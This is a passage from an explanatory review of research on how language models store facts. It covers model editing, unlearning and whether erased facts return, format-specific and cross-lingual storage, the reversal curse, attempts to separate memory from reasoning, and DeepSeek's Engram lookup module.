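People may also be unable to predict which facts an edit will damage. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes unwanted changes mainly to correlations between the model's internal vectors. By the formula above, an edit changes the output most for inputs whose keys resemble the edited fact's key. Two facts can have similar keys even if people see no connection between them, so a developer who checks only related topics would miss the damage.

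### Realistic tests and repeated edits

Editing studies have often reported success rates near 100 percent, partly because their tests made editing look easier than it is. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six methods to correct wrong answers from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The average success rate was 38.5 percent when they graded the model's full answers, compared with about 96 percent under the usual tests. On full answers, the success rate was 58.5 percent for ROME and 1.2 percent for GRACE, which stores edits in an added module.

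Two features of the usual tests accounted for most of the difference. The first is teacher forcing. If the right answer is "Horacio Coppola", the test supplies the beginning of the name and checks whether the model predicts the rest, so a model that would have started with the wrong name can still score well. The second is that the tests cut the answer off at the length of the right one, so whatever the model would have written next isn't scored. With short prompts and no teacher forcing, ROME scored 95 percent in Llama 3 when answers were cut off at that length, and 48 percent when the model generated text until it stopped on its own.

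Some of these failures reflect problems with the edited model's writing more than with its grasp of the new fact. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model repeated the correct name, "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", over and over. Others went on to contradict themselves, as in "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Both kinds of failure give the user a bad answer, but only the contradictions suggest that the model failed to take in the correction.

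Single edits did little damage to unrelated facts in these experiments. Repeated edits did a great deal. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 corrections one after another in each of three models and then tested all of them:

| Method | Corrections that still worked | Unrelated answers preserved |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.1 percent | 0 to 3 percent |
| MEMIT | 0 to 0.2 percent | 0 percent |
| Fine-tuning | 23 to 53 percent | 0 to 20 percent |
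| GRACE | about 2 percent | 100 percent |

No method did well at both correcting a fact across different wordings of a prompt and preserving everything else. GRACE preserved everything else because it left the original weights unchanged, but its corrections rarely worked when the prompt was reworded.

MEMIT's failure came under different test conditions from its earlier success with 10,000 edits. The earlier test made all the edits in a single calculation, which balances the new facts against one another. When edits arrive one at a time, the covariance term protects the average directions in ordinary text but gives no special protection to earlier edits. Yang and colleagues made 100 edits in five groups and saw the first group decay as they added later ones. The earlier test also checked only whether the new answer was more probable than the old one. Under realistic grading, even 1,000 simultaneous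 edits with MEMIT succeeded less than 30 percent of the time.

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes a similar decline in GPT-J. As successive MEMIT edits accumulated, the model's answers about similar subjects steadily got worse. With ROME, the gradual decline was much shorter, and a single edit was more likely to destabilise the model. A developer who tested a model after only the first few corrections might therefore notice little damage.

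### How unlearning works

To remove knowledge from a trained model, developers usually start with a forget set of questions and answers that the model should lose and a retain set that it should keep. A simple method called Gradient Difference trains the model to reduce:

a × (error on the retain set) − b × (error on the forget set)

The numbers a and b set the balance between keeping and forgetting. The minus sign rewards the model for getting the forget set wrong. Without a limit, this can damage the model far more than is needed to remove the answers. To limit this, SimNPO, a more recent method, trains strongly against an answer in the forget set while the model still gives it a high probability, and more weakly as that probability falls.

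Other methods first choose which parts of the model to change. MemFlex looks for components where the forget and retain sets would change the weights in different directions. AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME and MEMIT, changes the weights only in directions that should have no effect on a sample of preserved knowledge.

All of these methods can make a model stop giving an answer without removing the information behind it. The usual tests check only the model's outputs, so they don't show whether the information was removed or only suppressed.

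### The LACUNA testbed

To test whether unlearning changes the right weights, researchers need a model in which they already know where the facts are stored. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) made two such models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used an existing architecture and controlled which weights learned which facts during extra training.

The experiment divided 1,200 fictional people, with details such as email addresses, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, into six groups. Each group had its own 5 percent of the eligible weights, scattered at random through the network. Training text about a person could change only the weights of that person's group, while ordinary text could change any weight. Three groups supplied people to forget and three supplied people to retain. The tests used only details that the model had memorised.

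The researchers then applied each unlearning method and compared its changes with the known locations. Their localisation score is the chance that a randomly chosen weight from the forget groups shows more sign of deliberate change than one from outside them. Random changes would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. For comparison, they added an oracle that used Gradient Difference but could change only the weights that held the forgotten facts.

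In each test, the details to keep were of a different kind from those to remove. These are the results for removing email addresses from the larger model:

| Method | Forgotten text still predicted | Retained text still predicted | Localisation score | Change on a general knowledge exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 37.1 percent | 69.2 percent | 0.500 | +0.2 points |
| MemFlex | 1.6 percent | 100 percent | 0.500 | −1.5 points |
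| SimNPO | 9.8 percent | 100 percent | 0.512 | −28.8 points |
| Oracle | 1.6 percent | 100 percent | 0.911 | −1.5 points |

AlphaEdit did poorly at separating the two sets of people. In the smaller model, it damaged the details it should have kept slightly more than the email addresses it should have removed. Boglioni and colleagues found that AlphaEdit couldn't selectively remove information when the two sets used the same question-and-answer format, which is the same problem as overlapping keys.

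MemFlex's retention score overstates its performance. The score uses teacher forcing, and although the model still ranked each correct token first, the probability it gave to the retained answers fell from high values to nearly zero.

A good score on the retain set may be misleading. SimNPO perfectly preserved the facts about the retained people, but the larger model lost between 25 and 31 points on the general exam, depending on the kind of detail removed. Training had protected the facts in the retain set but not the rest of the model's knowledge. The oracle avoided this loss even though its weights also served other purposes, which is good evidence that facts can be separable without having dedicated weights.

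### Whether erased facts come back

Boglioni and colleagues next tried to recover the forgotten details. They briefly trained each model to answer questions about other people, whose details it had also memorised, and then asked about the forgotten people up to 200 times. The new training contained none of the forgotten details, so a model that produced them had probably never lost them. An email address is weaker evidence than a licence number, however, because it can partly be guessed from a name.

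Many of the unlearned email addresses came back with AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer with SimNPO, and fewer still with the oracle. Boglioni and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which unlearned knowledge also returned after further training or carefully chosen prompts.

They conclude that changing the right weights makes erasure more robust. The email results fit this conclusion, but the results for phone and licence numbers fit less well. For those numbers, SimNPO resisted recovery as well as the oracle did, even though its localisation score was barely above chance. SimNPO and the oracle also tended to leak the same people's details, so some facts may simply be harder to erase.

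The experiment does not show how much of the oracle's success came from knowing the right weights, because the methods also differed in other ways, such as how long they trained and how much of the network they could change. Running Gradient Difference on an equally large random set of weights would show how much the location mattered. The localisation score also disadvantages AlphaEdit, which changes whole matrices and could hardly pick out weights scattered at random within them.

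### Could better methods repair these failures?

Defenders of editing can reply that these are failures of particular methods and don't show that facts are inseparable. MEMIT supports this reply, since its better objective allowed thousands of edits, while ROME had broken down after dozens. Newer methods also address ripple effects directly. *ChainEdit* (2025), for instance, uses logical rules to carry an edit along chains of related facts. Most of the models in these studies are also small by current standards.

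Better objectives will probably help most when developers can specify in advance what should change and what should stay the same. A hospital correcting one drug dose, for example, could list and test all the questions that depend on it. But each method here protects only what its designers specified or sampled, using Wikipedia text, a retain set or logical rules. SimNPO's loss of general knowledge shows how much this can leave unprotected. For a broad subject such as virology, nobody could list every fact to keep or every consequence to remove.

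The case for better localisation is weaker. Hase and colleagues found that the leading way of locating facts hardly helped with editing them. Results from LACUNA's oracle suggest that exact locations would help, but Boglioni and colleagues knew those locations only because they had chosen them. They doubt that ordinary models always store memories in such confined places. If a model spreads a fact over many layers, or can reach it by a second route, even a better search may not find a small set of weights to change.

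The evidence suggests that developers can often change one answer in an ordinary model without much effect on unrelated subjects. They can't yet rely on the change to carry over to everything that follows from it, leave other facts about the same subject intact or survive many later edits. After attempted erasure, a model may also still contain information that it no longer outputs. For sensitive data, Boglioni and colleagues suggest that it may be better to confine memorisation to chosen weights during training than to search for the memorised data afterwards.

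## Whether a fact is stored once for every use

Editing a model often changes its answer to one question but not to another that depends on the same fact, possibly because the model stores a separate copy of the fact for each kind of question. Knowledge is task-invariant if the model uses the same stored item whatever form the question takes, as a well-designed database does.

Suppose a developer tries to remove a model's knowledge of how a pathogen spreads, and an auditor finds that the model now does no better than chance on multiple-choice questions about it. If the model stores that knowledge once for every use, the result is evidence that the knowledge is unavailable for other tasks too. But if the model stores a separate copy for answering multiple-choice questions, it might still draw on another copy when it writes a laboratory protocol, so the auditor would have to test each use separately.

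### Facts that appear in one format but not another

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested for task-invariance by following facts through training. They used OLMo-3, whose developers publish versions saved during training, and asked 105 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model about 230 facts, such as capitals and company headquarters, in six formats with ten wordings each.

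If a single store serves every format, a fact that the model can give in one format should be available in any other format it has learned to handle. Suppose the model first answers an open question about the French capital at step 90,000 of training, and learns to handle multiple-choice questions at step 99,000. It should then be able to pick Paris from a list by step 99,000. In general:

expected step = the later of (first step at which the fact appears in another format, step at which the model learns this format)

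| Format | Example | When the model learned the format | Facts that appeared by the expected step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | The capital city of France is | Step 70,000 | 31.9 percent |
| Fill in the blank | The capital city of France is ___. | Step 70,000 | 47.4 percent |
| Open question | What is the capital city of France? | Step 85,000 | 49.7 percent |
| Multiple choice | The same question with four options | Step 99,000 | 72.3 percent |
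| Negative multiple choice | Which of two cities is not the capital? | Step 868,000 | 41.9 percent |
| True or false | The capital city of France is Paris. | Last stage of pretraining | 65.3 percent |

After excluding cases that couldn't test the prediction, Elhelo and colleagues had 1,031 pairs of a fact and a format. In 47.9 percent of them, the fact had not appeared by the expected step. The share was 50.3 percent for the 32-billion-parameter model. With a stricter standard for knowing a fact, the share fell to 33.5 percent in the larger model but hardly changed in the smaller one.

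These figures probably overstate how often a fact is missing. The researchers counted a format as learned once the model could reliably give a quarter of the facts in it. The model could still fail on up to three-quarters of the facts at that point, and any of those it already knew in another format could count as evidence against a single store. Some of these failures may have occurred only because the model was still learning the format.

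A single stored copy could also explain the order in which facts appeared. Facts that the model could produce unaided usually appeared in other formats too, at rates of 40 to 90 percent if true-or-false questions are left out. Facts that it could pick from options appeared in other formats only 3 to 42 percent of the time. A single weak record might be enough to recognise Paris in a list but not to produce it. Elhelo and colleagues suggest that choosing an answer requires less knowledge than producing one.

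They also tested statistically whether a single store serves every format. If it does, they reasoned, the logarithm of the right answer's probability should be the sum of one number for the fact and one for the format. The data departed from this pattern at every checkpoint, and in the finished model the departure accounted for 23 percent of the variance.

But a single store can also make probabilities fall by different proportions when the format changes. Suppose a model has a strong record for France and a weak one for Chad, and gives their capitals with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.73. A harder format lowers both answers' scores by the same amount before the model converts scores into probabilities. The probabilities might then be 0.73 for France, a fall of about a quarter, and 0.12 for Chad, a fall of 84 percent. If fact and format effects added up in log probabilities, the two falls would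 be proportionally equal. A better test would be whether facts keep the same order from strongest to weakest in every format.

A model that fails a question in one format may pass it in another, either because it has two records of the fact or because it has one that is hard to reach. An auditor can draw this conclusion without knowing which explanation is right.

### Masks for one fact in one format

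Elhelo and colleagues then looked for the components behind each answer in finished OLMo-2 and Gemma-2 models. For each pair of a fact and a format, they trained a mask, a list that marks every attention head and MLP neuron as either kept or removed. Training minimised the sum of four penalties:

necessity + sufficiency + specificity + 10 × sparsity

- The necessity penalty is the squared difference between the right answer's probability after removal and the level of guessing, which is 0 for an open question and 0.25 for four options. In formats with options, an extra penalty requires the wrong options to gain the lost probability. Otherwise the mask could succeed by destroying the model's ability to handle the format at all.
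- For sufficiency, the researchers replaced "France" in the prompt with a placeholder such as "xx", then copied in the selected components' activations from a normal run. The penalty grows as the probability of "Paris" moves away from its normal value.
- The specificity penalty grows if removing the components changes the model's answers about other facts in the same format, or about the same fact in other formats. It also grows if copying their activations restores any of those answers.
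- The sparsity penalty grows with the share of heads and neurons selected.

The representative case tested the official languages of countries in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, with wordings that were not used to train the masks. Removing a mask's components lowered accuracy on the target by 29 to 89 percent, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8 percent. Copying the components' activations into the damaged prompt recovered 69 to 102 percent of the accuracy lost on the target. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-2, accuracy on the target fell by 10 to 93 percent, and accuracy on other answers changed by at most 2 percent.

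The masks were easier to separate for formats in which the model has to produce an answer. These formats averaged 0.11, compared with 0.21 for formats with options, on a score where 0 means that removal destroys only the target.

Gemma-2-9B recovered much of the accuracy it lost from the removal of components when it reasoned step by step. When the model had to name a landmark's country directly, removing the components for the format in use cut accuracy by 20 to 72 percent. When it wrote out its reasoning first, the loss was 12 to 30 percent. The researchers then removed the components for a different format, choosing for each fact the format whose removal did the most damage. Accuracy fell by at most 8 percent for direct answers and by 11 to 31 percent for answers after reasoning. They infer that reasoning draws on components for several formats. For example, a model given a multiple-choice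 question might first write "the Kharga Oasis is in Egypt", as it would when completing a sentence, and then match Egypt to an option.

This is plausible, but a damaged model also has more chances to make a mistake when it reasons, because it writes many more words. Removing the same number of randomly chosen components would help separate the two explanations. Either way, developers who block a model's direct answer shouldn't assume it has lost the fact if it can reason in writing.

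### Copies or routes

The masks might isolate separate copies of a fact or separate routes to one copy. Elhelo and colleagues argue against a single store with a separate reading mechanism for each format. With such a store, removing a reading mechanism should impair the model's use of every fact in that format, and removing a stored fact should impair its use in every format. Removing the components they found had neither effect. They add that a mechanism specific to one fact and one format encodes which fact it serves, so their conclusion doesn't depend on whether it counts as storage or reading.

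For someone who wants to delete a fact, it matters whether a component contains the fact or only identifies it. For example, a component could carry the information "this is the question about France's capital, in multiple-choice form" while another part of the model supplied "Paris".

Because of the specificity penalty, the masks can show that format-specific components exist but can't rule out a shared store. Removing a neuron that stored the French capital for every format would harm all six formats, so training would steer the mask away from it. The sufficiency test doesn't help either, because the copied activations come from a complete run and may contain an answer that other components supplied.

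The masks for different formats had almost no components in common, but this is also weak evidence for separate copies. The researchers at first barred each mask from using components already chosen for the same fact. When they removed this restriction, masks for two formats still shared only about 5 percent of their combined neurons, compared with 0.4 percent for random sets. But masks can differ greatly even when they suppress the same knowledge, according to *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* (2023), which introduced the method the researchers adapted. In that paper, masks over individual weights, trained from different random starting points, overlapped by only 3 to 4 percent. Removing three such masks together suppressed the knowledge several times more strongly than removing one, so each mask was apparently one of many ways to disrupt the same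 answers.

In that earlier work, masks over whole neurons overlapped more, at 34 to 44 percent. Elhelo and colleagues also masked neurons, so this is some reason to think that their 5 percent overlap reflects a real difference between formats. But the earlier masks were for sets of facts in GPT-2 Small, selected about 5 percent of the network and were less precise. A comparison between several masks trained for the same fact in the same format is still missing.

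Elhelo and colleagues concede that they don't know how many sets of components support a fact, within one format or across formats, and that a set which restores the answer may not contain the whole fact. Their results are good evidence that models use partly different components for different formats, but much weaker evidence that each format has its own copy of the fact.

### The reversal curse

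A model that learns "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey through Time'" may be unable to say who directed "A Journey through Time". Researchers call this failure the reversal curse and often describe it as learning "A is B" but not "B is A". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that this shorthand can mislead, because swapping the two names doesn't always give a true statement. A fair test has to use the inverse relation, such as "directed by" for "director of".

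The associative memory described earlier has a similar limit. It converts the key for France into the value for Paris, but a model cannot run the weights backwards to get from Paris to France, so it would need another entry with Paris as the key. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) likewise attributes the reversal curse to the order in which models read and predict text, rather than to a failure to understand inverse relations. Training on both orders largely removed the curse.

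*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) asked whether training that lets a model reverse a fact gives it one fact that works both ways or two separate facts. The models saw most facts in both directions, but saw 200 or fewer test facts in some datasets, and half of them in another, only in the forward direction. Models trained in the ordinary way, to predict the next word, scored close to zero on the missing reversals. Models trained to fill in hidden words scored between 60 and 100 percent on three datasets, and ordinary language models trained with a version of this method scored between 17 and 99.5 percent. If training never required a model to predict the first name in a fact, its score on reversals fell to zero.

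Even in the models that succeeded, the activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart. A simple classifier also couldn't tell whether a step between activations led from a fact to its reverse or to some other fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models store two entries. The distance alone is not strong evidence, because they measured activations just before the answer, and a model about to produce "Daphne Barrington" should differ from one about to produce a film title. They also note that the classifier could detect only linear patterns. The fall to zero is more persuasive, since it shows that learning a fact forwards doesn't by itself make it available backwards.

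An auditor who asks a model what a named compound does may therefore not learn whether the model can name a compound with that effect.

### The same fact in different languages

There is more evidence for sharing across languages. Anthropic found that its Claude models use some of the same features for English, French and Chinese. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2025) also found very similar features across languages, followed by processing specific to the output language.

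Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, found where language affects the recall of a fact. They copied the vector at the end of an English prompt into the same position in a prompt in another language. The vector carried both the relation asked about and the language of the answer, and the models applied both to the subject of the second prompt. In two of the three models, the relation appeared in the vector at earlier layers than the language did. The models therefore processed the subject largely independently of language, but the way they extracted the answer depended on it.

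A fault in this last step can look like missing knowledge. In an example from *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025), a model answering in Chinese correctly arrives at "Ottawa" in its middle layers but then writes the Chinese name for Toronto. An audit in Chinese would therefore miss a fact that the model has.

Learning a fact in one language often fails to make it available in another. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) further trained a small English model on Persian text, after removing every sentence that named a subject in the test questions. On facts it had learned in English, the model picked the right Persian answer from five similar options 39.9 percent of the time. A model trained on the full Persian text scored 59.7 percent, and one trained on no Persian scored 27.5 percent. Removing a similar amount of unrelated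 text did not lower the score, so the missing sentences explain most of the difference between the first two models.

The model had never seen these subjects' names in Persian script, so it may have had the facts but been unable to connect the names to them. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) supports this explanation, since adding the subject's English name to a question substantially improved answers in other languages. But seeing a name is evidently not enough to make the connection, because accuracy on all facts fell further, from 32.4 to 28.0 percent, when Oji and colleagues put the Persian names back in neutral sentences.

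Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, show that the same kind of network can learn to store a fact once for every use or separately for each. They trained very small transformers on invented people's births and deaths, described in two artificial languages. Every model recalled facts almost perfectly in the language it had learned them in, but accuracy in the other language ranged from 40 to 100 percent. The models that did well had developed similar internal representations of a fact in both languages early in training. A score for this similarity had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy across languages. A version of the score based on how examples would change the weights, instead of on activations, had a correlation of 0.94, which suggests that the successful models used many of the same weights for both languages.

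Models tended to represent the languages separately when a language was easy to recognise and helped predict the answer, as when Spanish text mentions Spanish cities more often. Making the language less predictive of the answer improved transfer between languages, even without adding facts that appeared in both.

Models may also store facts separately for different question formats, for the same reasons. A multiple-choice question is easy to recognise, and exam questions cover different subjects from ordinary prose. If models do this, developers could encourage shared storage by presenting the same facts in many formats during training. Elhelo and colleagues suggest including intermediate reasoning in the training data for a similar purpose.

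### Whether capable systems will unify their knowledge

In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, Thane Ruthenis accepts that current models don't appear to have a unified world-model, citing as evidence that ROME edits work in only one direction. Ruthenis expects this to change, since a system may need a unified world-model only once it can plan across many domains, or to turn out partly an illusion, since researchers may have failed to recognise one that is already there.

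The argument for storing each fact once starts with a system that plays chess and also argues with people. If the two activities never affect each other, it can keep separate knowledge for each. But if it argues with its chess opponent during a game, a heated exchange may explain a careless move, and the opponent's strategy may show how they think. The system might also start an argument to distract them. To plan this, it has to combine knowledge of chess with knowledge of people, and it can't know in advance which other facts will matter. Ruthenis concludes that a capable planner needs access to everything the system knows, in a consistent format.

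This is a good argument for shared access, but shared access doesn't require storing each fact only once. A company can give its planners access to every department's records while each department keeps its own. Written reasoning may already let a language model do something similar by putting a fact from one set of components into text that the rest of the model can read. Ruthenis also cites evidence that the human brain pools information during conscious thought. On that account, the information stays in separate compartments the rest of the time, so the comparison also supports shared access more than single storage.

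Comparisons of model size so far give little indication of whether larger models store a fact once for every use. The larger OLMo-3 model's results violated the single-store prediction about as often as the smaller one's on the main measure, but less often on the strictest. Both models are far less capable than the systems Ruthenis has in mind.

Some recent theorems seem to support Ruthenis. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently varied set of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The proof reconstructs the model from the agent's choices as it pursues different goals. The reconstructed model's error shrinks as 1/√n, where n is roughly the number of steps the goals require, so the error halves when the goals are four times as long. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial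 Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less general agents and to settings with incomplete information and randomness.

These theorems show that a highly capable agent must have learned something about how its environment works, but not how it organises that knowledge. The reconstruction uses only the agent's actions, so it would give the same result for two agents that always act alike, even if one had a single store and the other a separate copy for every task. "World model" also has a narrower meaning here than in Ruthenis's essay. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term remains ambiguous and that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment. In the theorems, the term means a way of predicting what will follow from an action, which an agent could have without any separate record of (France, capital, Paris).

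### Entity cells and format-specific components

The format-specific masks appear at first to conflict with the entity cells that Yona and colleagues found. In Qwen2.5-7B, a single neuron in an early layer seemed to give access to the model's knowledge about Barack Obama, whereas Elhelo and colleagues found different components for each format.

Both studies could be right about the same model, because their methods look for different things. Yona and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to a subject whatever the question about it. Elhelo and colleagues penalised any component that affected the same fact in more than one format. If a neuron identified France in every question about the country, removing that neuron would harm answers in every format, so training would keep it out of the masks.

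One arrangement that fits both is that the model identifies the entity in the same way for every format, then extracts the answer differently for each. Early layers would identify France however the question mentions it, and later components would produce "Paris", select option 1 or label a statement true. Fierro and colleagues found this pattern for languages, with models processing the subject in a shared way but extracting the answer differently in each language.

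The fit is still a conjecture, because Elhelo and colleagues did not study Qwen2.5-7B, the model with the clearest entity cells, and Yona and colleagues asked models to supply an answer, not to choose one or judge a statement. If the conjecture is right, suppressing the cell for France should worsen performance in all the formats, and most format-specific components should come later in the network than the cell.

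Even that result would not show where "Paris" comes from. The model might store the fact once, between the entity cell and the components for each format, and a developer could then remove it from one place. Or each format's components might supply "Paris" themselves, and the developer would have to find them all, including those for formats nobody had thought to test.

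## Whether factual memory can be kept apart from reasoning

Suppose a hospital uses a model whose information about drugs is out of date. If the model held its facts separately from its ability to reason, the hospital could replace the part that holds the facts, without finding or editing individual ones, and the model would reason about patients as well as before. Dugan and colleagues made a replacement like this in a one-layer transformer, but its task needed hardly any reasoning.

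Most tasks need both memory and reasoning, so researchers compare tasks that need them in different proportions. A model has to answer closed-book questions from its weights. Open-book questions come with a passage that contains the answer, and logic puzzles state nearly everything the solver needs. A model whose memory was perfectly separate from its reasoning could lose all its facts and still do well on open-book questions and logic puzzles.

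That result alone would not show that recall and reasoning are separate, because facts might be more fragile than logic. Almost any damage to a model might erase obscure birth dates before it erased the meaning of "not". *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) therefore proposes a test in both directions. Disrupting the parts used for recall should impair factual recall and spare reasoning, and disrupting the parts used for reasoning should do the opposite.

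Training might separate factual memory from reasoning in an ordinary transformer without anyone intending it. Designers can also build the separation into the architecture, and then the main question is whether the model uses the parts as intended.

### Removing the weights that few texts need

The most direct attempt to find a separation between factual memory and reasoning in an ordinary model comes from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) sorted the components of a model's weights by how widely the model uses them, then removed the least widely used.

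Their measure is based on the loss, the model's error in predicting text. Curvature is how steeply the loss rises as the weights move in a given direction. The rise is steep in some directions and barely noticeable in others.

A small change to the weights that produce a memorised passage ruins it, so some directions have very high curvature for that passage. But different passages depend on different directions. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1,000 for one passage and zero for 999 others, while a second has a curvature of 50 for all 1,000. The averages are 1 and 50. Averaged over a large body of text, the directions that matter for only one passage therefore look flat compared with those that matter for many.

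Nobody can calculate the full curvature of a large model, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC. For each weight matrix W, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens. Record the vectors that enter W and the gradients at its output, which measure how much the loss would change if each output number changed.
2. Find the main directions along which the inputs vary (v₁, v₂ and so on) and the main directions along which the gradients vary (u₁, u₂ and so on).
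3. Rewrite W as a sum of components, each of which reads from one input direction and writes to one output direction. The estimated curvature of a component is the average squared size of the inputs along its v, multiplied by that of the gradients along its u.
4. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for 60 percent of the total, and set the others to zero.

The researchers did this to the matrices that feed the neurons in three of the 32 MLP layers of OLMo-2 7B, a model whose developers publish its training data. The edited model kept very different shares of its original scores on different kinds of task:

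| Task | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3 to 16 percent |
| Mathematics | 66 to 74 percent |
| Closed-book facts | 74 to 86 percent |
| Open-book facts | 93 to 99 percent |
| Logical reasoning | 95 to 106 percent |

Mathematics is higher in the table than it should be if the method separated memory from reasoning. One word problem asks for the total number of sheep in three cities. Seattle has 20, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original and correctly calculated 80 and 160, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Its score on a test of multi-step arithmetic fell from 29.2 to 11.6 percent, while its score on evaluating expressions such as "not True and False" rose from 76.4 to 81.2 percent. Merullo and colleagues don't know whether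 the model had memorised sums or whether exact calculation needs weights that few other tasks use.

The edit also affected some facts much more than others. The edited model lost 78 percent of its accuracy on the chief executives of companies, but only a few points on the largest cities of countries, which come up far more often in text. It still completed "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The edit therefore seems to separate weights by how many texts depend on them. This differs from separating facts from reasoning, because a common fact can survive the edit when the ability to do a sum does not. However, the common facts may have survived because the model also stores them in the 29 layers that the researchers did not edit.

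### Memorised text and factual knowledge

The edit worked best on verbatim recall. Merullo and colleagues collected passages for which the model, given 64 tokens, reproduced the next 48 exactly. On passages they had not used to choose their settings, the edit cut the rate of exact reproduction from 99.9 percent to 3.4 percent. The edited model could finish 16.1 percent of a set of famous quotations. Another method, which trains the model on examples of the text to be forgotten, did about as well on the first set (6.0 percent), but the model could still finish 60 percent of the quotations.

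Memorised text differs from factual knowledge, however, because a memorised passage is one particular sequence of words, while a fact can be worded in many ways. Given the opening words of the first Harry Potter novel, the edited model still put the Dursleys in Privet Drive, but it added "London" and departed from the text. On a closed-book trivia test, its score fell only from 78 to 65 percent. A model can therefore lose nearly all its ability to recite memorised text and still keep most of its factual knowledge.

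Removing a model's ability to recite text might satisfy a publisher who objects to the model reciting its books, but not an overseer who wants it to lose its knowledge of a pathogen. The model could still explain in its own words what it could no longer recite. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have fully removed even the memorised text, and they expect some of it to return after further training.

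The high scores for logic also call for some caution. Before the edit, the model scored 15.2 percent on a puzzle about tracking seven shuffled objects, which is about what it would get by guessing, so this test could hardly reveal any damage from the edit. The edited model was somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, with its perplexity (a measure of error) rising from 19.0 to 22.8. The researchers also tested only one direction and did not find weights whose removal would destroy logic and spare facts.

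### Comparing layers

Another common proposal is that lower layers recall facts and higher layers reason with them. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) supports this by comparing a model's activations when it answers immediately with its activations when it reasons first. In a Qwen and a Llama model, the activations were similar in the lower layers and diverged in the higher layers. But the lower-layer activations might be similar just because the model is processing the same question.

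Removing layers gives stronger evidence. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025), accuracy on mathematical word problems fell sharply when the researchers removed middle or deep layers. The models need those layers for mathematics, but they may need them for facts too, because every answer passes through the later layers and causal tracing suggests that attention there carries a recalled fact to the end of the prompt.

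*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader comparison. It scores 16 models on 24 benchmarks and examines the internals of a few of the models. It treats knowledge and reasoning as two ends of a continuum, with tasks that mainly require recall closer to the knowledge end and tasks that require combining or transforming information closer to the reasoning end.

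In their clearest experiment, the researchers trained a probe at each layer to predict the right option in a multiple-choice question from the model's activations just before it answered. For two sets of science and medical questions, the probes became more accurate through the middle and later layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe beat always guessing the most common option by 69 percentage points on one set and 22 on the other, compared with 18 on a logic test and 11 on a mathematics test. In a Llama and an OLMo model, probes for the logic and mathematics tests barely beat guessing at any layer. The difference between the two kinds of task remained when the researchers swapped the instructions that came with the questions.

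These probes show when an answer is available, but they don't show where the model stores its facts. A model can often recall a scientific term before it writes anything, but it may have to write out several steps to solve an equation, and until it does, there is no answer for the probe to find. Wang and colleagues warn against concluding that reasoning information is absent, and they ran no ablation or patching experiments, which could show what the layers do.

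The researchers also found that such comparisons can easily mislead. In Qwen2.5-7B, the lowest layers seemed to process some benchmarks differently from others, judging by how many numbers in each vector were close to zero. Adding the word "Answer:" to the end of every prompt shrank the differences and considerably changed the order of the benchmarks. The knowledge and reasoning benchmarks didn't differ significantly on this measure with or without the added word.

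*Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) reports a similar problem. Recall and reasoning prompts could be distinguished using first-layer activations with a score of about 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models have done little reasoning by that layer, and the two sets of prompts came from different datasets, so the early activations may have reflected differences in vocabulary and format.

The evidence from ordinary models suggests that factual memory and reasoning are separate only to a degree. Rare facts and memorised text depend more than logic does on weights with few other uses, but nobody has found a boundary that would let a developer separate the weights that store facts from those used for reasoning.

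### Engram's table of phrases

Designers can build a boundary between factual memory and reasoning instead of trying to find one in an existing model. Engram, a memory module from the Chinese company DeepSeek and Peking University, adds a very large table to a transformer. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* that ordinary models waste computation by rebuilding familiar things in every run. In one earlier experiment, a model reading "Diana, Princess of Wales" represented the last word as a country in its first layers and as a royal title a few layers later. It didn't represent the particular woman until layer 6, whereas a table could supply that information in one step.

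When the model reaches "Wales", Engram works as follows:

1. **Take the latest words.** The module forms sequences from the last two tokens ("of Wales") and the last three ("Princess of Wales"), ignoring differences such as capital letters.
2. **Hash them.** A hash function is a fixed formula that turns any sequence into a row number. Engram applies eight such functions to each of the two sequences, which gives 16 rows. Unrelated phrases sometimes share a row, but they are very unlikely to share all of them.
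3. **Fetch the rows.** Each row holds a list of numbers learned in training. The module joins the 16 lists into one vector, e.
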